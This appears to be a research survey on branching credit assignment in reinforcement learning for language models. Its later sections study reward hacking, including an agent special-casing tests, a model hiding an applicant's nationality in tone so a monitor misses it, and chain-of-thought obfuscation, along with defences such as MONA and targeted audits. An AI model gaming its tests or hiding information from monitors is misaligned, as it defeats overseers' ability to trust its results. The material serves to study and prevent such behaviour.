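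In the comparison of one, three and nine branches described earlier, the model learned fastest in wall-clock time with nine, even though each step took the longest. VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which matters when good problems are scarcer than compute.

These timings compare VinePPO with PPO, which has to train a second model. A GRPO run, which doesn't train a second model, could have sampled more rollouts in the time VinePPO spent on branches.

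### How badly the value network ranked steps

VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so Kazemnejad and colleagues checked how accurate those estimates were. By the end of training, about 65% of the predictions from PPO's value network for the larger model on MATH were within 0.05 of the averages from 256 continuations.

They then sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the network gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, the network did little better than the 20% expected from guessing, while estimates from nine branches picked the best step much more often.

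The network's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in values, a good score on a standard measure of training. But a network can score well by recognising which problems are easy and which solutions have clearly gone wrong, whereas credit for a step depends on much smaller differences between prefixes that share almost all their text.

The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suggest that the network can rely on memory for openings, which resemble the training data, but that later text is more varied. Branch estimates became more accurate towards the end because the outcome was usually settled by then. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes solutions more varied, PPO's training diverged while VinePPO learned faster.

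### What counts as an equal budget

A comparison of branching with separate rollouts can match the number of scored endings, the number of generated tokens or the training time. Matching one does not match the others for a tree such as TreeRL's, because its endings share their early text. If a tree splits in two at each of three equal levels, it has eight endings but only 14 segments, each a third of a rollout long, so it uses about as many tokens as 4.7 separate rollouts. For the same number of tokens, the tree produces more endings than separate rollouts. But its eight endings share only two openings, so they are less informative about how to begin than eight separate rollouts would be.

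Li, Gu and colleagues, in *TreePO Enhancing Policy Efficacy and Inference Efficiency with Tree Modeling*, report that a model trained with such trees scored 58.2% on mathematics when taking the majority answer from 16 samples, compared with 46.6% for GRPO. A version with tree sampling but without tree-based credit scored 54.6%, so the sampling accounted for 8.0 points of the gain. Their conference poster gives no shared token or time budget for these training runs, so the gain is not evidence that training with trees improves a model more for the same compute.

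The poster's headline figure of 43% fewer GPU hours comes from comparing two ways of sampling answers from the same trained model. The one that used fewer GPU hours lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 54.7%. A wider tree kept accuracy at 58.1% and saved about a fifth of the GPU hours.

### Branching against GRPO with extra rollouts

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, PROVER, starts with groups of eight agent runs in which one to three succeed. A separate language model compares a successful run with the failures and picks a segment of up to four turns that may explain why it succeeded. The trainer restores the environment just before and just after the segment and samples eight branches from each point. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the trainer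 adds the increase to the segment's GRPO weight.

The researchers also gave GRPO enough extra rollouts to match PROVER's total over 100 updates, which meant groups of between eight and 12. They tested two models on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator), WebShop and SearchQA (questions that require searching Wikipedia). The table shows average success rates in per cent, along with the duration of an update for the larger model in minutes:

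| Method | 2B model | 4B model | ALFWorld, minutes | SearchQA, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 | 3.39 | 1.39 |
| GRPO with extra rollouts | 53.6 | 59.8 | – | – |
| Segment Policy Optimization, tree | 42.4 | 60.4 | 7.18 | 4.65 |
| Segment Policy Optimization, chain | 50.5 | 60.6 | 6.73 | 4.77 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 | 3.73 | 2.25 |

The extra rollouts did not help GRPO, and PROVER scored about 5 points higher with both models. With the number of rollouts matched, GRPO probably generated more tokens, because a branch from the middle of a run is shorter than a complete run. But all of GRPO's extra rollouts went to the same 16 tasks per update. Using more tasks would have reduced the noise from sampling tasks, which neither larger groups nor branches can reduce.

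PROVER's updates also took 10% longer than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA, and the researchers did not train GRPO for longer to compensate. But in the software-repair experiment described earlier, branching beat GRPO after equal time on the same hardware.

The results for Segment Policy Optimization show that branching can be worse than not branching. Guo and colleagues designed the method for mathematics, so Jung and colleagues had to adapt it. Their chain version cut each eligible successful run into thirds and sampled branches at the two internal boundaries. Their tree version split twice, after a fixed number of actions each time. On ALFWorld, the tree version took more than twice as long per update as GRPO despite generating 35% fewer tokens, so comparing token counts alone would have been misleading. Jung and colleagues attribute the extra time to waiting for one level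 to finish before starting the next and to restoring environments. These adapted versions are not a fair test of the original method, which was more accurate than GRPO on grade-school mathematics.

Most of PROVER's benefit seems to come from where it branches. With a random segment in place of the judge's choice, the larger model averaged 59.7%, slightly below GRPO. On SearchQA, random segments appeared to help in 19.5% of cases, compared with 62.5% for segments the judge chose. This matches what Samanta and colleagues found for random restarts in mathematics.

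PROVER also biases credit upward, because it keeps positive estimates and discards negative ones. A segment with no effect therefore still gets a bonus on average, about 0.10 when the success rate is one half and there are eight branches on each side. The bias does less harm if the judge usually picks useful segments.

The reported spread in PROVER's scores comes from repeating the evaluation three times without repeating the training, so it doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be several points. Replacing the judge with a larger model from the same family lowered the SearchQA score from 47.0% to 43.8%, but that drop may reflect variation between training runs as much as the quality of the judge.

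### Spending a fixed budget where outcomes vary

The extra rollouts in these experiments went to fixed places. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, instead keep the total fixed and move samples to the prompts and prefixes most likely to produce both successes and failures. A small predictor estimates the chance of success, $v$, before sampling. The probability that $m$ rollouts include both outcomes is

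$$1-v^m-(1-v)^m$$

If the model solves a prompt with probability $v$, the chance that four independent rollouts include both a success and a failure is 0.88 when $v=0.5$ but only 0.19 when $v=0.95$. The trainer can skip a prompt that the model nearly always solves and use that compute on other prompts. After the first rollouts finish, the trainer can use the same reasoning to choose where to add branches within them.

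A second result is that, from a prefix with value $V$, the expected sum of the squared changes in value over the rest of the rollout is exactly $V(1-V)$. This is 0.25 when $V$ is 0.5 and about 0.02 when $V$ is 0.98, so there is little credit to find by branching below a prefix with a value of 0.98, however many steps remain.

On questions that require linking several facts, TRACE raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy 2.8 points above competing methods that used the same amount of sampling. The gain comes from choosing both prompts and prefixes better. A trainer could get the benefit of better prompt selection without branching, by giving more ordinary rollouts to prompts with mixed outcomes.

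### A better value network

The audit of PPO's value network showed that one way of predicting values works poorly, but other ways may still work. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed how the network represents values and needed no extra rollouts.

A standard value network predicts the value of each prefix separately. Its predictions matched the branch averages on whether the value rose or fell between successive points in a solution only 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. TPPO's network instead outputs a change in value for each token and adds up the changes to get the value.

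The changes add up if the network works with log-odds, $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, instead of probabilities. By Bayes' rule, for a reward of 0 or 1,

$$\log\frac{V(s')}{1-V(s')}-\log\frac{V(s)}{1-V(s)}=\log\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{P(a\mid s,\text{failure})}$$

where $s'$ is the prefix after step $a$. In the counting problem, the policy adds the 33 in 3.6% of the successful continuations and 75% of the failed ones. The logarithm of that ratio is about −3.04, which takes the value from 0.7 to 0.1. The network never sees these ratios. It learns from the final rewards alone, as PPO's normally does, but an output at one token now affects the predicted value of every later prefix.

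With eight rollouts per prompt, TPPO raised average math accuracy from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO scored 35.4% and 38.5%, respectively. With only one rollout per prompt, where GRPO has no group to compare, TPPO also beat PPO by 7.5 points on the larger model.

The network still predicts the effect of individual steps poorly. In a test with a fixed policy, it predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard network trained with the same loss. The large gain in accuracy therefore probably comes mostly from better value estimates. PPO in this set-up weights a token by the final reward minus the predicted value, so better estimates can help even if they don't identify precisely which step caused a change.

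Wang and colleagues compared TPPO with PPO, GRPO and two other PPO variants in their main experiments, but not with a branching method. VinePPO's advantage over an ordinary value network may shrink or disappear against TPPO's value network. Branches remain useful for checking such a network. Wang and colleagues used about 5.9 million continuations to measure its errors at a few checkpoints, which would take far too much compute to do at every update.

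### When every branch fails

If no branch ever succeeds, the average reward is zero before and after every step, so every step gets zero credit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this case with a puzzle in which a model has to find a path through a star-shaped network. In the hard version, ten paths of ten nodes each led out from the centre, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model never found the right one.

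Neither VinePPO nor GRPO learned anything on the harder version of the task. VinePPO never succeeded, even with more branches per step and about five times as much training. On an easier version with three short paths, which the model initially solved about 20% of the time, both methods worked, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than GRPO.

When a stronger model continued from the policy's prefixes, about half or more of the steps received non-zero credit, but the policy still failed and often began repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger model's approach to the problem was too different from the policy's.

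Changing the training problems solved this. When half of them had five paths of five nodes, the model gradually learned to solve the hard version too, using only the final reward. Easier problems did not always help. When the easier problems had only two paths, the model learned to explore two paths and then guess. When their paths had two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to search.

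Branching can still help if success is rare but possible, since the model may be much more likely to succeed from some prefixes than from the original prompt. But if a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 50 extra rollouts have only a 0.5% chance of producing a success. It then makes more sense to use the compute on easier problems or a better starting model.

### How often papers match budgets

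Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment for language models, including many that use no branches. Forty compared their method with a baseline that learns from whole rollouts, and 39 tested the effect of the credit method separately. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and another 21 did so partly. Twenty-one quantified the overhead of assigning credit.

The papers gave even less evidence about whether differences were due to chance. Of the 42 papers, ten repeated the training, seven repeated only the evaluation, and 21 reported no uncertainty. Among the 15 papers on reasoning, one repeated its training. The papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field, but they are still a good reason to doubt a lead of one or two points from a single run.

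Zhang found no systematic answer to whether a fixed compute budget should go to more rollouts or finer credit, and conjectures that finer credit becomes more worthwhile as rollouts get longer. Broadcast credit does get noisier with length, but the compute needed to branch at every step also grows faster than the compute needed to sample more rollouts. The conjecture is therefore much more plausible for methods that branch at a few well-chosen points than for methods that branch at every step.

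### When to branch

Branching is most likely to be worth its compute when the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same prompt, a few decisions account for much of the difference, and the trainer can find those decisions with little compute. Branching late in a rollout takes less compute because the branches are short. For agents, restoring the environment also has to be fast and accurate. The case for branching is stronger when training problems are scarce, because the trainer can't sample more prompts instead.

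A small pilot can check most of this before training. The trainer freezes the policy, selects cut points with the intended rule, and samples branches before and after each step. The step's credit is the difference between the two success rates. With nine branches on each side and success rates near one half, chance alone gives the credits a standard deviation of 0.24. If the measured credits vary no more than that, they are mostly noise. A measured standard deviation of 0.30 would suggest that the true credits have a standard deviation of about 0.19, because the variances of the true credits and the noise add. Repeating the pilot with random cuts shows whether the rule selects better cut points than chance.

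The next comparison is with GRPO, or with PPO and a good value network, on the same hardware for the same number of hours. The extra time should be available to the baseline for more prompts as well as larger groups. If branching makes each update take 1.9 times as long, it has to reach the same test accuracy in less than about 53% of the baseline's updates to be faster overall. If the expected gain is only a few points, each method needs several training runs.

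Branching can also stop being worth its compute partway through training. One sign is that sibling rollouts increasingly reach the same answer as the policy becomes more certain, as they did in the Qwen runs described earlier. Other signs are processors waiting for environments to restart and branch points clustering at prefixes where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. A trainer who sees these signs can branch less often, move the compute to harder prompts, or return to ordinary rollouts for the rest of the run.

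## Which behaviours are reinforced when the reward can be gamed

Branch credit measures how much a step raises the computed reward. If a step raises that reward by fooling the verifier, its advantage is real, and a better estimator only measures it more accurately. Branching therefore does not stop reward hacking, but it can change how soon the policy finds a hack, what other text the update reinforces with it, and how easily developers can trace it.

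### A hack with a positive advantage

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and gets a reward of 1 if the visible tests pass. At one point it chooses between an honest fix and special-casing the tests, which means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. It chooses special-casing 20% of the time. Special-casing passes the tests 90% of the time, and an honest fix passes them 40% of the time. The expected reward before the choice is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

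For simplicity, assume that every honest fix that passes really repairs the bug and that special-casing never does. The value in real fixes is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the two ways of scoring give opposite credits:

| | Passes tests | Credit from tests | Really fixes bug | Credit from real fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | 90% | +0.40 | 0% | −0.32 |
| Honest fix | 40% | −0.10 | 40% | +0.08 |

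Broadcast credit has the same expected value as the branched estimate, as shown earlier, but it is noisier. With a baseline of 0.5, the 40% of honest fixes that pass get +0.5 and the rest get −0.5, which averages −0.10. An estimate from nine branches on each side is positive only about a quarter of the time. Broadcasting still discourages honest fixes in the long run, because the extra noise averages out over many rollouts.

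If one parameter controls the log-odds of special-casing, the expected update to that parameter is the probability of special-casing times its advantage, or 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08. If the agent special-cased 1% of the time, the update would be only 0.005, so a rare hack becomes more common slowly at first, then faster. When the agent special-cases 90% of the time, the pass rate has risen from 50% to 85%, but the rate of real fixes has fallen from 32% to 4%.

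Using live branches to assign credit keeps the model from gaming learned step scores, as it does in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, but it doesn't help here because the error is in the final reward itself.

### Credit for steps that lead to a hack

The hack also affects the credit of earlier steps. Suppose the agent first decides whether to open the test file, and opens it in a quarter of its runs. After opening it, the agent special-cases the tests 60% of the time. Otherwise it does so about 7% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 20%. Opening the file raises the value from 0.50 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, so this harmless-looking step earns +0.20. If the reward counted only real fixes, opening the file would lower the value from 0.32 to 0.16 and earn −0.16.

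Opening a test file can be good practice, and the software-repair agent described earlier found the tolerance it needed that way. In this example, opening the file receives credit only because of what this policy tends to do next. If the agent never special-cased the tests, the value would be 0.40 whether or not it opened the file, and the credit would be zero.

Broadcast credit also reinforces opening the file, by +0.20 on average. But a method that searches for the steps that best explain success may concentrate its branches on that step. PROVER, for example, would give its bonus for raising the success rate to opening the file or to special-casing the tests, unless the judge recognised the hack.

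### Refusing credit from later outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to withhold this credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the rewards that follow it. MONA uses only the step's immediate reward, $r_t$, and an overseer's approval, $r^A_t$:

$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_{j\ge t} r_j\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_t+r^A_t$$

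The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but it must judge the step without seeing its results. Opening the test file would then earn credit only if the overseer considered it a sensible way to work on the bug. It would not receive credit for the +0.20 that comes from later special-casing.

In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a solution. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered, and for writing a solution that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor solutions passed. With MONA, which used the same rewards, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on thorough held-out tests.

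In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision in the data, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

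Branches cannot supply the approval. The researchers had a frozen model continue from the rewritten application and used the outcome of its decision as the approval score, which is close to crediting a step with branches from a fixed policy. The hack returned because the frozen model's decision also depended on the tone of the text.

MONA also withholds credit from good steps whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In tasks with only a final reward, credit for every earlier step would depend entirely on the overseer's foresight. In early 2025, the researchers recommended better monitoring for current systems and proposed MONA for much more capable ones.

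MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of code that hard-codes the expected test outputs. In the bug-fixing example, if the tests ran immediately after the agent special-cased them, that step would still be rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

A trainer can also compromise by counting rewards a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. The agent could collect the reward twice by blocking a camera with one box. Looking further ahead made the agent more likely to find this hack, but also helped it complete the task when the overseer's judgements were noisy.

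### How soon the policy finds a rare hack

Training can reinforce a hack only after the policy has tried it. If the policy hacks 1% of the time at some decision, the probability of seeing at least one hack is $1-0.99^8$, or 7.7%, in 8 samples and 27.5% in 32. Branching can increase the number of samples at that decision without increasing the total. If a quarter of ordinary rollouts reach the decision, 32 rollouts give about eight samples there, while 32 branches started at the decision give 32.

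Restarting failed attempts can also produce hacks where the original attempts were honest. In the bug-fixing example, 96% of failures come from honest attempts. When the model retries four times from just before it chooses an approach, at least one retry produces a special-cased solution 59% of the time, and that solution will usually score higher than the other retries.

A larger sample is more likely to contain a hack, but it doesn't necessarily make the average update stronger. With RLOO, a larger sample contains more hacks, but each has a smaller share of the average, so the expected update is the same. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the expected update depend on group size. If every honest attempt fails and every hack passes, a lone hack gets a weight of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, in a group of eight and $\sqrt{31}$, or 5.57, in a group of 32. After averaging over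 each group, the expected push towards a hack that appears in 1% of samples is about twice as large with 32 samples as with eight.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most evidence on how soon hacking takes over. It reports 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. One loophole let the model supply its own test function, and another gave full reward for passing only the examples shown in the prompt. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first update in which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

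Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could make hacking start earlier. The researchers suggest that more rollouts make the policy more likely to discover a rare hack. But the larger groups also increased the samples per update from 256 to as many as 1,024, so the result does not isolate the effect of group size. These were complete rollouts from the prompt, so they give only indirect evidence about branching from a shared prefix.

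The initial rate of hacking was a poor predictor of onset, as some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. The same starting model also behaved very differently depending on the order of the problems. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. In the environment with visible examples, hard-coding was rare at first compared with ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass, but it eventually dominated.

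A simulator that learns from a few small training runs predicted the onset of hacking in others, with an average error of 11.3% for the median onset. When the simulator was used to choose the order of the problems, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. A trainer could use a similar simulation to compare branching schedules, though this one doesn't represent the steps within a rollout.

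The effect of a hack found in a branch depends on how the trainer uses that branch. VinePPO trains only on the original rollout, so it does not directly reinforce the hack. However, the hack raises the estimated value of the prefix the branch started from, which gives more credit to the steps leading there. Methods that train on the branches also reinforce the hack itself.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

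Many verifier errors do much less harm than a hack. Suppose the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, and these errors depend on nothing else. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the expected computed reward is

$$\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Branch credit subtracts one average reward from another, so the constant $\rho^+$ cancels and every true credit is multiplied by $J$. With error rates of 10% and 20%, $J$ is 0.7, so a true credit of +0.08 for an honest fix becomes +0.056. The sign is still right, but measuring the credit takes roughly twice as many branches. Special-casing reverses the signs because the error rate depends on the step. The tests accept 90% of special-cased solutions and none of the failed honest ones.

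In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions reduced final accuracy on competition mathematics from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, on arithmetic problems, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with this verifier reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an accurate verifier.

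In that second study, the damage depended on the exploit's advantage multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start, the same product that gave an update of 0.08 in the bug-fixing example. But random errors can still do harm, since a different model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found audits of verifiers for agents, but no studies of how those verifiers' errors affect training.

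To see these effects directly, researchers need to know the true reward of every rollout. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, created a task where they could compute it. A model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. The program has 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute which features determined each decision. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with several faulty verifiers and also scored every rollout with an exact verifier.

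One faulty verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. After 150 updates, the faulty verifier gave it an average score of 0.940, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

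Other faults had different effects:

- A verifier that checked only whether the model named the right decision gave almost every rollout full marks. In 137 of the 150 updates there was no difference to learn from, and the true score ended at 0.714.
- A verifier that misread each feature at random 5% of the time still allowed the model to reach 0.821. At 15%, the true score fell to 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs.
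- A verifier with one of the program's rules missing gave inaccurate scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly. The model reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, about as good as with the exact reward.

The last result is encouraging for branch credit, which depends on differences between siblings' scores, so an error that shifts every sibling's score equally does not affect it. A trainer can test for the more dangerous errors before training by having the verifier score pairs of answers whose quality is known and counting how often it scores the worse answer higher. The padding-prone verifier made this mistake about 21% of the time.

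In ten further runs with different software and models, padding always left the true score lower than it was with the exact reward, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for this difference, but none accounted for it.

### Why more branches cannot expose the hack

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), prove that no method can identify which accepted answers are hacks from the verifier's record alone. The verifier returns 1 for an accepted answer whether that answer is correct or a hack, so the samples, rewards and gradients are the same in both cases. Branches scored by the same verifier make the record longer but do not help to tell the two cases apart.

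The proof does not rule out that a person or another model could read the code and notice that it special-cases the tests. That reader would be adding a judgement about correctness that the verifier did not provide.

Moya and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier with a wrong answer. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. Afterwards, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

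They then repeated the training with audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. Their method lowers the probability of the hacks that the audits find, but first removes any part of this update that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate is rising. Every accepted answer is either a hack or correct, so any probability taken from the hacks goes to correct answers. After training, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were. The task was unusually favourable, because there was one obvious hack and the audits were always right.

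### Where to spend a limited number of audits

Random audits do not always work so well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to choose which answers to check with GRPO. With the formula they use for the standard deviation, a passing answer in a group of $K$ with $k$ passes gets the weight

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

In a group of 16 answers, a hack gets a weight of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes and 0.56 if it is one of 12 that pass. Catching a hack that is the only passing answer therefore prevents a much larger update in the wrong direction, so the method audits the groups with the fewest passes first.

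One experiment used programming problems in which the model could supply its own test function, and started from a model that hacked in 24% of rollouts. The trainer could audit a third of the passing answers by checking them against the real tests. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes almost eliminated hacking within about ten updates in all three runs. Near the end of training, 36% to 52% of rollouts were hacks when the trainer audited groups in random order, and 46% to 56% were hacks when it audited random individual answers. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many audits, because fewer answers passed once hacking declined.

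The penalty for a caught hack mattered as much as the choice of answers. If all the passing answers in a group are hacks and each gets the same reward as a failure, all the rewards are equal, so the group has no effect on training. Li and colleagues instead set the reward for a caught hack as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. A pass gets 3.5 and a failure gets 0.5, so a caught hack gets −2.5, and training discourages the hacks exactly as strongly as it would have reinforced them. When caught hacks got the ordinary failure reward, choosing the groups carefully was no better than choosing them at random.

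A budget of one tenth of the passing answers was too small, and hacking remained at 40% and 45% in two runs. The experiments also lasted only 40 updates and assumed that the real tests could not be gamed.

Auditing sibling branches could show where in a rollout the tests and the real outcome begin to disagree, and so which steps led to a hack. Auditing only the finished rollout shows just that it was a hack. In the bug-fixing example, hacks make up 36% of the passing branches that start before the agent opens the test file, 77% of those that start just after it opens the file, and 100% of those that start after it special-cases the tests.

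The trainer only needs to audit branches that pass the tests, about 11 on average if nine branches start before the agent opens the file and nine start after. The trainer could then compare the +0.20 credit from the tests with the −0.16 from real fixes, and use the second. One comparison would be noisy, so establishing a pattern would take audits from many rollouts. The experiments by Li and colleagues chose among complete answers to the same prompt and did not test audits at cut points inside a rollout.

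Branching also makes it less likely that training reinforces incidental text. Suppose the agent writes a closing message after special-casing the tests. The chance of passing is 90% whatever the message says, so its true credit is zero. With broadcast credit, its words get +0.5 in 90% of these runs and −0.5 in the rest. These updates cancel over many possible wordings, but if a batch contains only one such run, the update usually favours whatever wording the agent used. The average squared weight on the message, which indicates how much random change the message adds to the policy, is 0.25 with broadcast credit and 0.02 with nine branches on each side.

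Training on outputs can also change the reasoning written before them, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows, and neither kind of credit prevents this.

### Testing whether branching changes hacking

No published experiment appears to have compared reward hacking under branch credit and broadcast credit with the same model, verifier and compute. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) comes closest, training models in text versions of small grid worlds. The agent sees one reward, while a hidden score measures whether it behaved as the designers intended. In one world, the agent should avoid a shortcut but is punished for taking it only when a supervisor is present.

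Çağatan and Zhao compared GRPO with GiGPO, which credits individual steps by comparing actions that different runs took from the same state. Both methods led to the same exploit. The researchers conclude that credit assignment was not the main problem, because the models never tried the safe route. Better credit assignment probably would not have helped anyway, since the shortcut earned more visible reward when the supervisor was absent. The comparison did not test branching, because GiGPO relies on runs that happen to reach the same state, and each group had only four runs.

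A direct test could use the programming environment with the replaceable test function, because the real tests provide a trusted score for every rollout. It would need four versions of training from the same starting model:

1. Broadcast credit with ordinary rollouts.
2. Broadcast credit with extra rollouts that use as much compute as branching.
3. Branch credit, with training only on the original rollouts.
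4. Branch credit, with training on the branches as well.

All four versions should use the same clipping and reward normalisation, since differences in either can change the average update. The researchers should compare not only the time until hacking takes over but also real success at equal visible pass rates, because a method that learns faster may reach both honest solutions and hacks sooner without favouring hacks more than the others do. If branching only reduces noise, real success should fall behind visible success similarly in all four. More hacking in the fourth version than in the third would suggest that training on the branches spreads the hacks found in them.

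Starting some runs with a hack rate of 1% and others with 20% would help separate how the model discovers a hack from how the hack becomes more common. Researchers should also track the credit given to preparatory steps, such as inspecting how the grader works.

The test would need many repetitions. When Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs of the same recipe into two sets of five, the median onset of hacking differed between the sets by about 24% on average. Their runs with the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours each, so 20 runs of each version would take about 3,900 GPU-hours, plus the compute for the branches and extra rollouts. Their own 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours in total.
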